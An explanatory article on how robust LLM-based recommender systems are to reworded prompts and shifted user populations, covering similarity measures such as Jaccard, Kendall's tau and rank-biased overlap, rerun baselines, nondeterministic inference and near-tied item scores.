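# Robustness of LLM recommender systems to reworded prompts and shifted user populations, and how to evaluate it

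## How language models recommend, and what robustness means

A recommender system picks a short list of films, products, songs or articles for one person from a collection too large to look through. Most such systems have used collaborative filtering, which identifies each user and item by a number and uses no text. It learns from large records of ratings or purchases which users are similar, then suggests to each user what similar users liked. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, takes text as input and generates text as output. In the past few years, researchers and companies have begun to use LLMs as recommenders by describing a person's past choices in ordinary language and asking for a list.

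Language models can also support a conventional recommender, for example by turning product descriptions into numerical features. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this "LLM-enhanced" recommendation and reserves "LLM-based" for systems in which the model itself produces the recommendations. Wording matters most in LLM-based systems (LLM recommenders, for short), because every list they produce depends on a prompt that someone could have worded differently.

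### One film request from start to finish

Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B to recommend films without training any of them for the task. They drew their viewers from MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, and selected 25 films that each viewer had rated highly. These films formed the viewer's interaction history, the record of items that a user has watched, bought, rated or clicked. In the prompt, they first cast the model as a professional film recommender, then told it to work from the viewing history and "recommend movies this viewer is likely to enjoy", listed the 25 titles in a fixed order, and asked for 30 new titles as a numbered list without commentary.

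The model processes this text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one token to the text, and repeats until the list is complete. A single film title may take several tokens. Greedy decoding always adds the most probable token, while random decoding, or sampling, draws one according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. If the odds between two tokens are 3 to 2 at temperature 1, they become 9 to 4 at temperature 0.5 and about 58 to 1 at temperature 0.1. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

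The model outputs text, which ordinary software called a parser has to turn into items. Gan and Dong's parser ignores differences in case, punctuation and release year, then looks for an exact or near match for each title among the known films. The first 20 films make up the list.

Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, have a compact notation for these steps. Slightly simplified, it is:

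x = φ(H; d),  y = f(x),  R = parser(y)

H is the user's interaction history, and d is an optional description of the user, such as an age group. A prompt that leaves d empty is a neutral prompt. The function φ is the template that puts H and d into words, and x is the finished prompt. The model with its decoding settings is f, its raw output is y, and R is the list of recommendations. Templates can be very short. One ChatGPT prompt in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) consists of the words "I like", the user's history, and a request for 50 recommendations.

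A change in R can start at any of the three steps, and the parser is worth checking. MovieLens stores one film as "Matrix, The (1999)", but a model may well write "The Matrix". A parser that fails to match the two will record a changed recommendation although the film is the same. A parser can also misread rankings given as numbers. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka, 2025) had models rank numbered items, using a prompt that included an example of the answer format. In the example, item 102 comes first, 103 second and 101 third, and the answer is [3,1,2], which gives the ranks of items 101, 102 and 103 in turn. Read as an order of items, [3,1,2] would mean 103, 101, 102. If a model switched between these two conventions when the prompt was reworded, its recommendations would seem unstable even if its underlying ranking had not changed.

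### Four kinds of system

Gan and Dong's set-up, prompting without training, is the easiest to build because it needs only a template and access to a model. However, it does not restrict the output to the catalogue, the fixed set of items that a system may recommend. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Netflix, reports several problems with untrained models, including that they favour globally popular titles and recommend titles that Netflix does not carry.

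Supplying a candidate list removes the catalogue problem. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, again without recommendation training, on data covering news, books, films and local businesses. They gave each model a user's history and 20 candidates to rank, one of which the user had chosen. In a working service, a program that needs less computation would first cut the catalogue down to such a list, so the language model could only reorder the items that program selected. A parser is still needed, but only to read labels. When a model returned only part of a ranking, Kusano and colleagues placed the missing items at random, and after five failed attempts they used an entirely random order. A stability test on that pipeline would therefore partly measure the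 random placement.

Other developers fine-tune the model on the catalogue, which means they continue training an existing model on examples of the task, changing its weights. Goksu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a mixture that included 99,900 recommendation examples from MovieLens 1M, with every film title placed between a start marker and an end marker. Their decoder stores all 3,883 catalogue titles in a prefix tree, whose branches spell out the titles token by token. After a start marker, the decoder assigns zero probability to any token that doesn't continue a path in the tree and rescales the remaining probabilities. It allows the end marker only once a title is complete.

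Adding the tree to a model that had learned only the output format cut out-of-catalogue recommendations from 2.08% to zero. Accuracy barely changed, but almost none of the outputs contained the ten films requested. When the researchers also built the catalogue constraint into training, every output had ten entries, although about a tenth of the entries were repeats. Each figure comes from a single training run.

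Netflix's GenRec is similar, but it scores every item in the catalogue instead of generating titles, so there is no free text to parse. Its fine-tuned model produces all the scores from a single pass over the viewer's history, which is given as text.

An assistant that searches the web first has no fixed catalogue. It issues search queries, receives pages and writes its recommendations from them, so f now contains a search engine, and two lists can differ simply because the pages did. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-5.4-mini and claude-sonnet-4-6 with their makers' own web-search tools. (The researchers work at Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how assistants present brands.) ChatGPT's shopping research has the same design. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research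 in ChatGPT*, it asks the shopper clarifying questions, searches the internet and returns a personalized buyer's guide. Search and catalogue can also be mixed, however. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Shopping now takes more of its picks from product feeds, the structured lists that shops supply.

### Scoring a list

Researchers test a recommender by hiding an item that the user liked and checking whether the system recommends it. The hit rate, HR@k, is the share of users whose hidden item appears among the first k recommendations. NDCG@k (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also gives more credit for a higher position. For one hidden item at rank r, it equals 1/log₂(r + 1) if r is at most k and zero otherwise. An item within the first k therefore scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. For several hidden items,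 NDCG@k is the sum of these values divided by the largest sum that any ordering could reach.

A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many items the system had to choose from. Goksu and colleagues' fine-tuned model, in its best configuration, reached an HR@10 of 12.47% over 4,995 users, while ten films drawn at random from 3,883 would succeed for about 0.26% of users. Wu and colleagues' Llama ranker put the right item in its top ten for 54.6% of users on news and 69.7% on books, but it chose from only 20 items, so a random ordering would score 50%. Gan and Dong's figures are higher, between 79% and 90% on MovieLens for prompts that also stated the viewer's gender or age. However, they counted 20 recommendations and hid the last fifth of each viewer's interactions, so any one of several films counted as a hit. Because the tests differ in these ways, their results cannot be used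 to rank the systems against one another.

Counting only the hidden item as correct is also narrow, because a film the viewer would have loved but never rated counts as a miss. In *Beyond NDCG*, Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021) argued for supplementing scores on held-out data with behavioural tests, which check how a recommender acts in chosen situations. Robustness tests are one kind of behavioural test.

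### Two requirements under one name

Wang and colleagues define robustness as the ability to provide consistent and reliable recommendations under perturbations and uncertainty, including the ability to cope with test data that differ from the training data. An LLM recommender must therefore handle both reworded prompts and shifted user populations, and these two demands can conflict.

One demand concerns paraphrase, a rewording that keeps the user's request and all stated facts the same. For example, Gan and Dong's instruction can be reworded as "Choose movies this viewer is likely to enjoy based on the viewing history below." This changes φ but not H or d, so the list should stay the same. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because random decoding can produce different lists from the same prompt. The fair standard is therefore the rerun baseline, the similarity between two lists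 when the same prompt runs twice (measured, for example, by the share of items in common). A system meets the demand if rewording the prompt changes its lists no more than rerunning it does.

A robust recommender should also maintain its quality when the user population changes. Suppose a film service tests its recommender on students and then opens to retired people. The new users have different histories, so they should get different lists, but those lists should be about as good, for example with an HR@10 close to the students'. This kind of change is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use, whether in its users, its items or the period. Quality can fall under such a shift. For Wu and colleagues' Llama ranker, the hit rate on books was 69.7% over all test cases but 58.4% over those where the hidden book had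 at most three interactions in the training records. On news, the corresponding comparison for rarely clicked articles showed no fall.

Stability under paraphrase alone does not show that a recommender works well. A program that recommends the same ten films to everybody would pass any paraphrase test. Real models can come close to this. Under standard conditions, Wu and colleagues' Llama ranker returned the candidates in the order supplied or in reverse in 46.1% of its rankings, and a ranker that copies its input order need not change its output when the instruction is reworded. Goksu and colleagues make the same point about sensitivity to demographic descriptions, where a model can look stable because it recommends badly, producing lists that depend only weakly on the input. A test therefore has to measure accuracy and responsiveness as well as stability, where responsiveness means that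 the list changes when the user's actual preferences change.

A robustness test has to distinguish a paraphrase from a new request. Jack and colleagues give an example from customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps a company's records of its customers and sales. "Best CRM" and "top CRM" are paraphrases, because a buyer who sent one could not reasonably reject a good answer to the other. "Best CRM for a small startup" is a different request. A product built for corporations with their own software administrators may be a good answer to "best CRM" but a bad one for a founder with six employees. An assistant that gives identical lists for "best CRM" and "top CRM" passes. If it repeats the corporate list for the startup, it fails, though a careless test would record the repetition as stability. In the notation, replacing "best" with "top" changes φ, while "for a small startup"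 adds a fact to d.

Jack and colleagues separate cosmetic rewordings from those that add a constraint, but the distinction is not always clear. They count "what are the best CRMs?", "recommend a CRM" and "compare top CRMs" as cosmetic variants, though taken literally these are requests for several products, one product and a comparison. An assistant that followed each instruction faithfully could therefore return lists of different lengths without being unstable in a way that matters to a buyer.

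It is less clear whether recommendations should change when the prompt adds a fact about the person. Gan and Dong add a single sentence, such as one stating that the viewer is female, and leave the 25 films in the viewing record unchanged. They treat a systematic change in the list beyond ordinary wording sensitivity as drift, because nothing in the viewing record has changed to justify it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, caution that such a change may reflect a legitimate difference in preferences. List similarity can't distinguish between these two explanations, so one has to check the new list against what the viewer went on to enjoy.

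## Measuring how far two recommendation lists differ

To judge whether rewording a prompt changes a list more than rerunning it does, we need to measure how similar two lists are. Researchers mostly use Jaccard similarity, Kendall's tau or rank-biased overlap (RBO), which can give very different values for the same pair of lists. Suppose one prompt returns S = (a, b, c, d, e), best first, and a reworded version returns T = (b, a, c, f, g). In T, the top two items swap places, c stays third, and f and g replace d and e.

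### Jaccard similarity and Kendall's tau

Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct items in either:

J = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

S and T share a, b and c, and together they contain seven distinct items, so J = 3/7 = 0.43. That sounds as if more than half the list had changed, although three of the five items survived. The reason is that each replacement adds two items to the denominator, the one that left and the one that arrived. For lists of equal length, the share of a list that changed is:

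1 − 2J/(1 + J)

Two lists of k items that share s of them contain 2k − s distinct items, so their Jaccard similarity is J = s/(2k − s), and the shared fraction s/k is 2J/(1 + J). In the example, this fraction is 0.40, or two items in five. A Jaccard similarity of 0.5 means that a third of the list changed, not half. Jack and colleagues use the same conversion but report turnover of about 33–38% between reruns, while the formula gives 24–33% for the Jaccard values they measured (0.50 to 0.61).

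The conversion fails for lists of different lengths. If one prompt returns three products and another returns the same three plus seven more, J is 0.3 and the formula gives 54%, even though the second list contains every product in the first.

Jaccard similarity ignores order, so S and its exact reverse score 1. It is therefore useless for comparing complete rankings of a fixed candidate list, which always contain the same items. Kendall's tau is better suited to that task. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, use it to compare a model's rankings of the same candidates after shuffling them in the prompt. For n items, tau is:

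τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists, D is the number in opposite orders, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. S and T share three items, which form three pairs. The order of a and b differs between the lists, but a comes before c and b comes before c in both. Tau is therefore (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

Tau gives a swap at the bottom of a list as much weight as a swap at the top. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) also points out that tau and similar measures cannot compare rankings that have only some items in common. Restricting the calculation to shared items avoids this problem but can hide a large change. The lists (a, b, c, d, e) and (a, f, g, h, b) have a tau of 1 because a precedes b in both, although three of the five items are different. If two lists share fewer than two items, tau is undefined,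 and an analyst who drops those cases from the average removes the users whose lists changed most.

### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed RBO for lists that are incomplete, share only some items and matter most at the top, such as search results. It starts from the agreement A_d, the share of the first d items that two lists have in common. RBO is a weighted average of the agreements at every depth, with weights that shrink as d grows:

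RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

The persistence parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1, is the probability that an imaginary reader moves on from each item to the next. This reader looks at 1/(1 − p) items on average, or ten if p = 0.9.

The sum has no end, but a recommendation list does. Extrapolated RBO fills the gap by assuming that the agreement at the last depth, K, would continue for ever. This adds p^K × A_K to the part of the sum that the lists supply. For S and T at p = 0.9, the steps are:

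| Depth d | First d items of S | First d items of T | Agreement A_d | Weight 0.1 × 0.9^(d−1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | a, b | b, a | 2/2 = 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | a, b, c | b, a, c | 3/3 = 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | b, a, c, f | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | b, a, c, f, g | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.066 | 0.039 |

The products add up to 0.265. The extrapolated part is 0.9⁵ × 0.60 = 0.354, and the total is 0.62.

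More than half of that score therefore comes from unseen items. Corsi and Urbano's formulas also give the limits of RBO here. It would be 0.42 if the two rankings had no further matches after fifth place, and 0.85 if they matched as early as possible. Longer lists reduce the share of the weight that falls on unseen items. Gan and Dong compare 20 films at p = 0.9, which leaves 12% of the weight beyond the end of the list, against 59% for five items. A lower p also reduces this share, but it changes what the score measures. At p = 0.5 the example scores only 0.46, because first place, where the lists differ, now has half the weight.

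Some researchers leave out the extrapolated part of RBO, so two identical five-item lists score 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 instead of 1. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (Betello, Siciliano and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by dividing by the maximum, which gives 0.265/0.410 = 0.65 for the example. The two example lists could therefore have a reported "RBO at p = 0.9" of 0.27, 0.62 or 0.65, so a paper needs to state the version, p and the list length.

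RBO combines membership and order in one number, so you can't tell from it alone which of them changed. It also penalizes reordering only lightly on short lists. For example, S and its exact reverse have an RBO of 0.74 at p = 0.9, although their tau is −1.

Systems that score items instead of writing out a list can produce ties. If software breaks ties by item number, tied items come out in the same order in both lists, and Corsi and Urbano show that this inflates RBO. One of their remedies averages the agreement over all possible orders of the tied items. None of the three measures accounts for what the items are, so replacing a film with its sequel counts as much as replacing it with an unrelated documentary.

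The choice of measure can affect how serious a change looks. In *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System*, Khirbat, Castells and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, for five films per MovieLens user. They then rescaled the ratings in the prompt, for example from 2/5 to 4/10, and averaged the results over ten runs. Compared with reruns of the unchanged prompt, tau fell from 0.91 to 0.48, but RBO fell only from 0.98 to 0.85 and the share of common items from 0.96 to 0.81. Reporting a measure of shared items alongside a measure of order shows how much the selection changed and how much the ranking did.

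Studies usually average the chosen score over all users. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022) calls this average *Rank List Sensitivity* and computes it with RBO and Jaccard similarity. Despite the name, a higher value means a less sensitive system.

### The rerun baseline

Comparing two wordings also means comparing two runs, and the same prompt can return different lists from one run to the next. This is expected with random decoding, but it also happens at temperature 0, where the list should be the same every time.

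*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause of nondeterminism to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the order of additions depends on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times.

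These differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The most probable next token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at all 62 the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts one at a time again changed nothing, which confirms that batching was the cause.

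A list of 20 films might take 150 tokens. If each token changed independently at a rate of 0.19%, about one list in four would contain at least one changed token. The model then generates the rest of the list from a different preceding text. Changes are likely at the start of a title, where a viewer's history may support several films about equally well.

Many commercial services no longer offer temperature 0. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent 70 prompts to seven models, each through two services, five times a day on two days. The task was checking documents against requirements, not recommendation. None of the 14 combinations of model and service reproduced all its outputs. Eight, including those with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the temperature setting, and Google's four accept it but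 ignore it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at temperature 0, but its output still varied within one day on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on 2 through Amazon's.

Developers who host a model themselves can remove this source of variation with software that fixes the order of additions regardless of batch size. Suzuki tested such software on Gemma 4 31B with eight senders active at once. Outputs varied on 58 of the 70 prompts without the software and were all identical, character for character, with it. The run took 18% longer with the software on. People who use a commercial service can only measure the variation, and this measurement is the rerun baseline.

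The calculation needs several runs of each wording. The baseline is the average similarity over all pairs of lists from the same wording. The paraphrase similarity is the average over all pairs that take one list from each wording. The paraphrase effect is the baseline minus the paraphrase similarity. Suppose reruns have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.60 and paraphrases 0.55. Rerunning the same wording then replaces 25% of the list and rewording replaces 29%, so only about four percentage points are due to the wording, whereas a study without reruns would attribute all 29% to it.

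The baseline should include reruns of both wordings, because a paraphrase may make the output more variable without favouring different items. It also has to use lists of the same length as the comparison, because the RBO between two runs in Khirbat and colleagues' test fell from 0.96 for lists of five to 0.85 for lists of fifty. In Suzuki's test, one Gemini model's verdict on each prompt stayed the same all day through both of Google's services, but the verdict on one or two prompts had changed the next day. Alternating reruns and paraphrases within the same period avoids mistaking such a change for an effect of wording.

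A well-matched baseline also accounts for errors in extracting recommendations from the output. Jack and colleagues had two language models extract the recommended brands from each answer, and the two extractions had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.65 to 0.67. They counted only brands that both models found, but some of the difference between reruns may still come from the extraction.

Betello and colleagues' results show that comparing lists without a baseline can mislead. They tested SASRec and GRU4Rec, two conventional recommenders that learn from sequences of interactions and use no language model. When they deleted each user's ten earliest interactions from a set of New York check-ins and retrained GRU4Rec, the new top-20 lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.075 with the old ones. Retraining on the full data with a different random seed, which sets the model's starting weights, gave 0.083,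 so the deletion changed the lists only slightly more than a new seed did. With SASRec on MovieLens 1M, a new seed gave 0.57 and deleting the ten latest interactions gave 0.11, so the deletion had a much larger effect than the new seed.

Gan and Dong apply the same subtraction to prompts that state a viewer's gender or age. They measure each change in the recommendation list as 1 − RBO, then subtract the average change for three paraphrases, because adding a sentence also changes the wording.

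### Steady accuracy can hide changing lists

Many studies test robustness by checking whether accuracy falls when the prompt changes. This cannot replace a comparison of lists. Suppose that a service tests two wordings on 100 users, with one hidden film for each:

| | Hit with wording 2 | Miss with wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit with wording 1** | 25 users | 15 users |
| **Miss with wording 1** | 15 users | 45 users |

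Rewording the prompt changed whether the hidden film appeared for 30 users. Because 15 of them gained a hit and 15 lost one, the hit rate stayed at 40%, which makes the system look perfectly robust. Even the 25 users with a hit both times may have received very different lists. If the second top ten keeps the hidden film but replaces the other nine, it still counts as a hit, although the two lists have a Jaccard similarity of only 1/19, or about 0.05.

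Betello and colleagues trained two models on four datasets, changing only the random seed between runs. Precision (the share of recommendations that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that a list includes) changed by at most 1.7%, while the Jaccard similarity of the top 20 ranged from 0.08 to 0.57. In the least stable case, GRU4Rec on the New York data, precision and recall changed by 0.1% although about 17 of the 20 recommendations were different. Each comparison used two training runs.

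The hit rate can also fall sharply when the lists barely change. If a rewording replaces only the hidden film in every top ten, the Jaccard similarity between the old and new lists is still 0.82, but the hit rate drops to zero.

It is debatable how much a changed list matters when accuracy stays the same. A catalogue may contain hundreds of films that would suit a viewer, so a different but equally good selection does the viewer no obvious harm. The change matters more to filmmakers, whose exposure then depends on how people phrase their requests, and to anyone trying to audit the system from a few prompts.

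### Testing whether the list responds to the user

A program that recommends the same ten films to everybody would score a perfect 1 on all three measures under every rewording. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) raises the same problem for tests of bias, which compare the list for a user with a stated attribute to the list for a user without one. An unbiased model would ideally have a similarity of 1, but that score may also mean that the model does not personalize.

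Language models can narrow recommendations in this way. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) evaluated a streaming recommender that used LLM-written user profiles. The recommender's coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's list, was about 80% lower than a simpler baseline's. Variety within each list was about 4% higher, so checking only individual lists would not have revealed the concentration.

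A responsiveness test detects it by changing the history instead of the wording. It needs two averages:

- Within-user similarity compares lists for the same history under different wordings.
- Between-user similarity compares lists for different users' histories under the same wording.

Within-user similarity should be close to the rerun baseline, and between-user similarity should be well below it. With invented Jaccard values, four systems might look like this:

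| System | Rerun baseline | Within users | Between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the same ten films to everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Draws ten films at random each time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Follows the history, whatever the wording | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Follows the history, but also the wording | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Even the random system shows no change beyond its baseline. But the last two columns are equal for both it and the program that always recommends the same ten films, so neither responds to the user.

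The target for between-user similarity depends on the collection, because people's tastes overlap more in some collections than in others. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) measures the average Jaccard similarity between users' histories, and finds less overlap on the music service Last.fm than on Amazon because Last.fm's range of items is larger and more fragmented. Two people with nearly identical histories should also get similar lists, so a finer version of the test replaces 5, 10 and then all 25 films in a viewer's history, and checks that the list differs more from the original each time.

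If the system ranks a candidate list, both user histories must be paired with the same candidates in the same order. Otherwise the output lists will differ because the candidates do, and a model that copies its input order will appear to respond to the history. Complete rankings of the same candidates always have a Jaccard similarity of 1, so the comparison needs tau or the overlap among the top few items.

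Even a large gap between the two averages does not show that the recommendations suit the user. A program could draw ten films at random, using a seed computed from each user's history. Its lists would be identical under every wording and different for almost every user, and only a measure of accuracy, such as the hit rate, would reveal the problem.

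## Why a reworded request changes the recommendations

When rewording a request changes the list more than rerunning the original request does, up to six causes may contribute: the prompt contains different tokens, many items are nearly tied, the model generates items in sequence, item titles influence the output, the wording contains clues about the user, and a web search returns different pages. Researchers have tested some of these causes directly, though seldom on recommenders. Others are inferences from how the systems work.

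### Different words, different tokens

A model replaces each token in the prompt with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using the tokens around it. "Recommend some films" and "Suggest some films" therefore start as different vectors. In *PARSE*, a master's thesis on the effects of linguistic variation in prompts, Lacalamita (2026) points out that prompts with different tokens are different inputs from the first layer onward, even if a human reader finds them equivalent.

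The effect of tokenization alone is hard to isolate, because a paraphrase usually changes the meaning slightly too. *Mind the Gap* (2025) comes close by testing Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU and varying only whether the space before the answer letter was a separate token or part of the letter's token. Accuracy was 61.5% with a separate space and 63.9% with a joined one. When numbers replaced the letters, the tokenizer separated the space either way, and accuracy was 62.2% in both conditions. So tokenization alone can affect accuracy, at least in question answering.

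### Distance between paraphrases inside the model

One might expect later layers to cancel these differences by bringing prompts with the same meaning together. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for this in the hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states of two paraphrases, then for small differences:

|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

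Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the same next token under the two wordings, and ‖h₁ − h₀‖ is the distance between the hidden states. The gradient g measures how sensitive the log probability is to small changes in the hidden state. If the distance were close to zero, the two probabilities would have to be almost equal.

Liu and Chu put 500 examples from each of several datasets into 12 equivalent templates and ran them on 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of two paraphrases grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones, and the upper limit on the difference between their outputs grew with it. In Qwen1.5-4B, reordering tokens changed the hidden states more than replacing a word with a synonym did. When they made the hidden states of two paraphrases identical at one layer, the output became less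 sensitive to wording.

This experiment confirms that the effect of wording travels through the hidden states, but the growing distance is weaker evidence. A high upper limit on the difference in probability doesn't mean that the difference is large. Hidden states also tend to get longer in later layers, so the distance between two of them can grow even while they point in similar directions. *TokDrift* (2025) compared directions instead, using program code rewritten so that it split into different tokens. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the similarity was high in the middle layers and dropped again at the output layer. Two wordings may therefore have similar representations midway through a model and still lead to different next tokens.

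Liu and Chu also found that in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. For a recommender, this would mean that the phrasing of the request affects the score more than the viewer's history does. However, raw scores can all rise or fall together without changing any probability, so the comparison may overstate the template's effect on the model's output.

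A paraphrase's distance from the original request inside the model is also related to the quality of the answer. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) gave Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model, 100 requests and ten paraphrases of each, and had a second model score the answers. For each request, they found the paraphrase with the worst answer and measured its distance from the original after the 20th of 40 layers. The score tended to fall more when the distance was greater, with a modest Spearman correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement in rank). The worst paraphrase was also further from the original than two paraphrases were from each other on average, but this may be because GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases and they resemble one another more than they resemble the original.

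*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 11,469 quiz questions, each reworded nine times. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-NeMo were more likely to answer a variant correctly if it was close to the original question. Here a separate text model measured this closeness, so the result does not concern the internal states of the models that answered.

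Some of the distant variants had also lost part of the original meaning. One original question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, while its variant asks for a "geographical location". Llama answered "Sudan's confluence" instead of Khartoum, which is a poor answer to the original but a defensible one to the variant. A large distance is therefore a reason to check a paraphrase by hand before attributing a changed answer to the model.

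### Nearly tied items

A difference in hidden states affects a greedy list only if it changes which token has the highest score. The model converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. Suppose only two titles are in contention, with scores of 2.00 and 1.95. Their probabilities are 51.2% and 48.8%, so greedy decoding picks the first. If a rewording raises the second score by 0.10, the probabilities swap and greedy decoding picks the second title, although each probability has moved by only 2.5 percentage points. If the first title had scored 4.00, the same rewording would have lowered its probability from 88.6% to 87.5%, and greedy decoding would still have picked it.

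The measured effect of rewording depends on the decoding method. In this example, ignoring rounding errors, two greedy decoding runs always choose the same title if the wording is the same and never do if it differs. With random decoding at temperature 1, two runs choose the same title 50.03% of the time if the wording is the same and 49.97% if it differs. The paraphrase effect nearly vanishes here because even reruns of the same wording agree only about half the time.

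Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested near-ties between token scores, though not in a recommender. They had five agents debate a health-policy decision, all running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding. After confirming that unmodified runs repeated exactly, they slightly changed the hidden state at a single token and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) where the top two scores had been close, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one token had been far ahead.

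Some of these nudges were as large as the hidden state. Nudges of at most a tenth of its length still changed the text in 142 of 3,840 trials at near-ties and in none of 1,920 elsewhere. In a separate test, nudges designed to close the gap between the top two tokens changed the text in 43.3% of trials, against 2.5% for nudges designed to widen it. The experiment shows that the text is easier to change at near-ties, but its nudges were artificial and did not imitate rewording.

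Evidence from recommenders is less direct. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation*, Kweon, Jang and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B to rank 20 candidate films for MovieLens 1M users. They produced five rankings per user with each of several methods, including rerunning the same prompt with random decoding and slightly editing the prompt, such as by replacing "Candidate [A]" with "Movie [A]". When they divided users into four groups by ranking accuracy, the films' positions varied least in the group with the most accurate rankings.

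Near-ties between scores would explain this pattern. When a user's history supports many films about equally, almost any edit to the prompt can reorder them, but when it clearly points to certain films, their scores are too far ahead for a small edit to do so. Accuracy is only a rough guide to the gaps between scores, though, since a model can rank the wrong film first by a wide margin. A stronger test would measure the gaps before rewording the prompt, then check whether the closest pairs are the ones that swap.

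### Early changes carry forward

The model generates each new token based on the text so far, so an early change can alter the rest of the list. If a rewording changes the first recommendation from *Alien* to *Toy Story*, the model may continue with more family films. In a list of 20, a near-tie between two titles can therefore affect every recommendation if it occurs at the start, but only the last if it occurs at the end.

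An early change does not always have such consequences. If two films are nearly tied for first place, the model may just swap them, so that both lists contain the same films in a different order.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 debate runs in which a nudge at a near-tie had changed the text. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in only four, and three of those ended with a different final decision. Because the researchers selected runs in which the text had already changed, these counts show that a small change can spread, but not how often it does.

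The size of this effect on recommendation lists is still an inference, but it may differ between designs. Netflix's GenRec scores all items in a single pass, so no item's score depends on the items ranked above it. A rewording can still shift the scores and swap items with nearly equal scores, but one swap cannot cause another.

### The form of item titles

The format of item titles in the prompt and output also affects the recommendations. Goksu and colleagues fine-tuned their model once on the original MovieLens titles, such as "Matrix, The (1999)", and once on normalized titles, such as "The Matrix (1999)". Normalization changed 714 of the 3,883 titles. HR@10 was 12.47% with the original titles and 10.67% with the normalized ones, a difference of about 90 users out of 4,995. The model also recommended more distinct films across all users with the original titles (1,859) than with the normalized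 ones (1,606).

One possible reason is the prefix tree, which permits only tokens that continue a catalogue title and rescales their probabilities. Rescaling does not change the order of the permitted tokens, but the decoder has to choose one of them even if the model gave them all low probabilities. For example, if the only two permitted tokens have probabilities of 0.51% and 0.49%, rescaling makes them 51% and 49%, and the recommendation depends on a small difference between two unlikely tokens.

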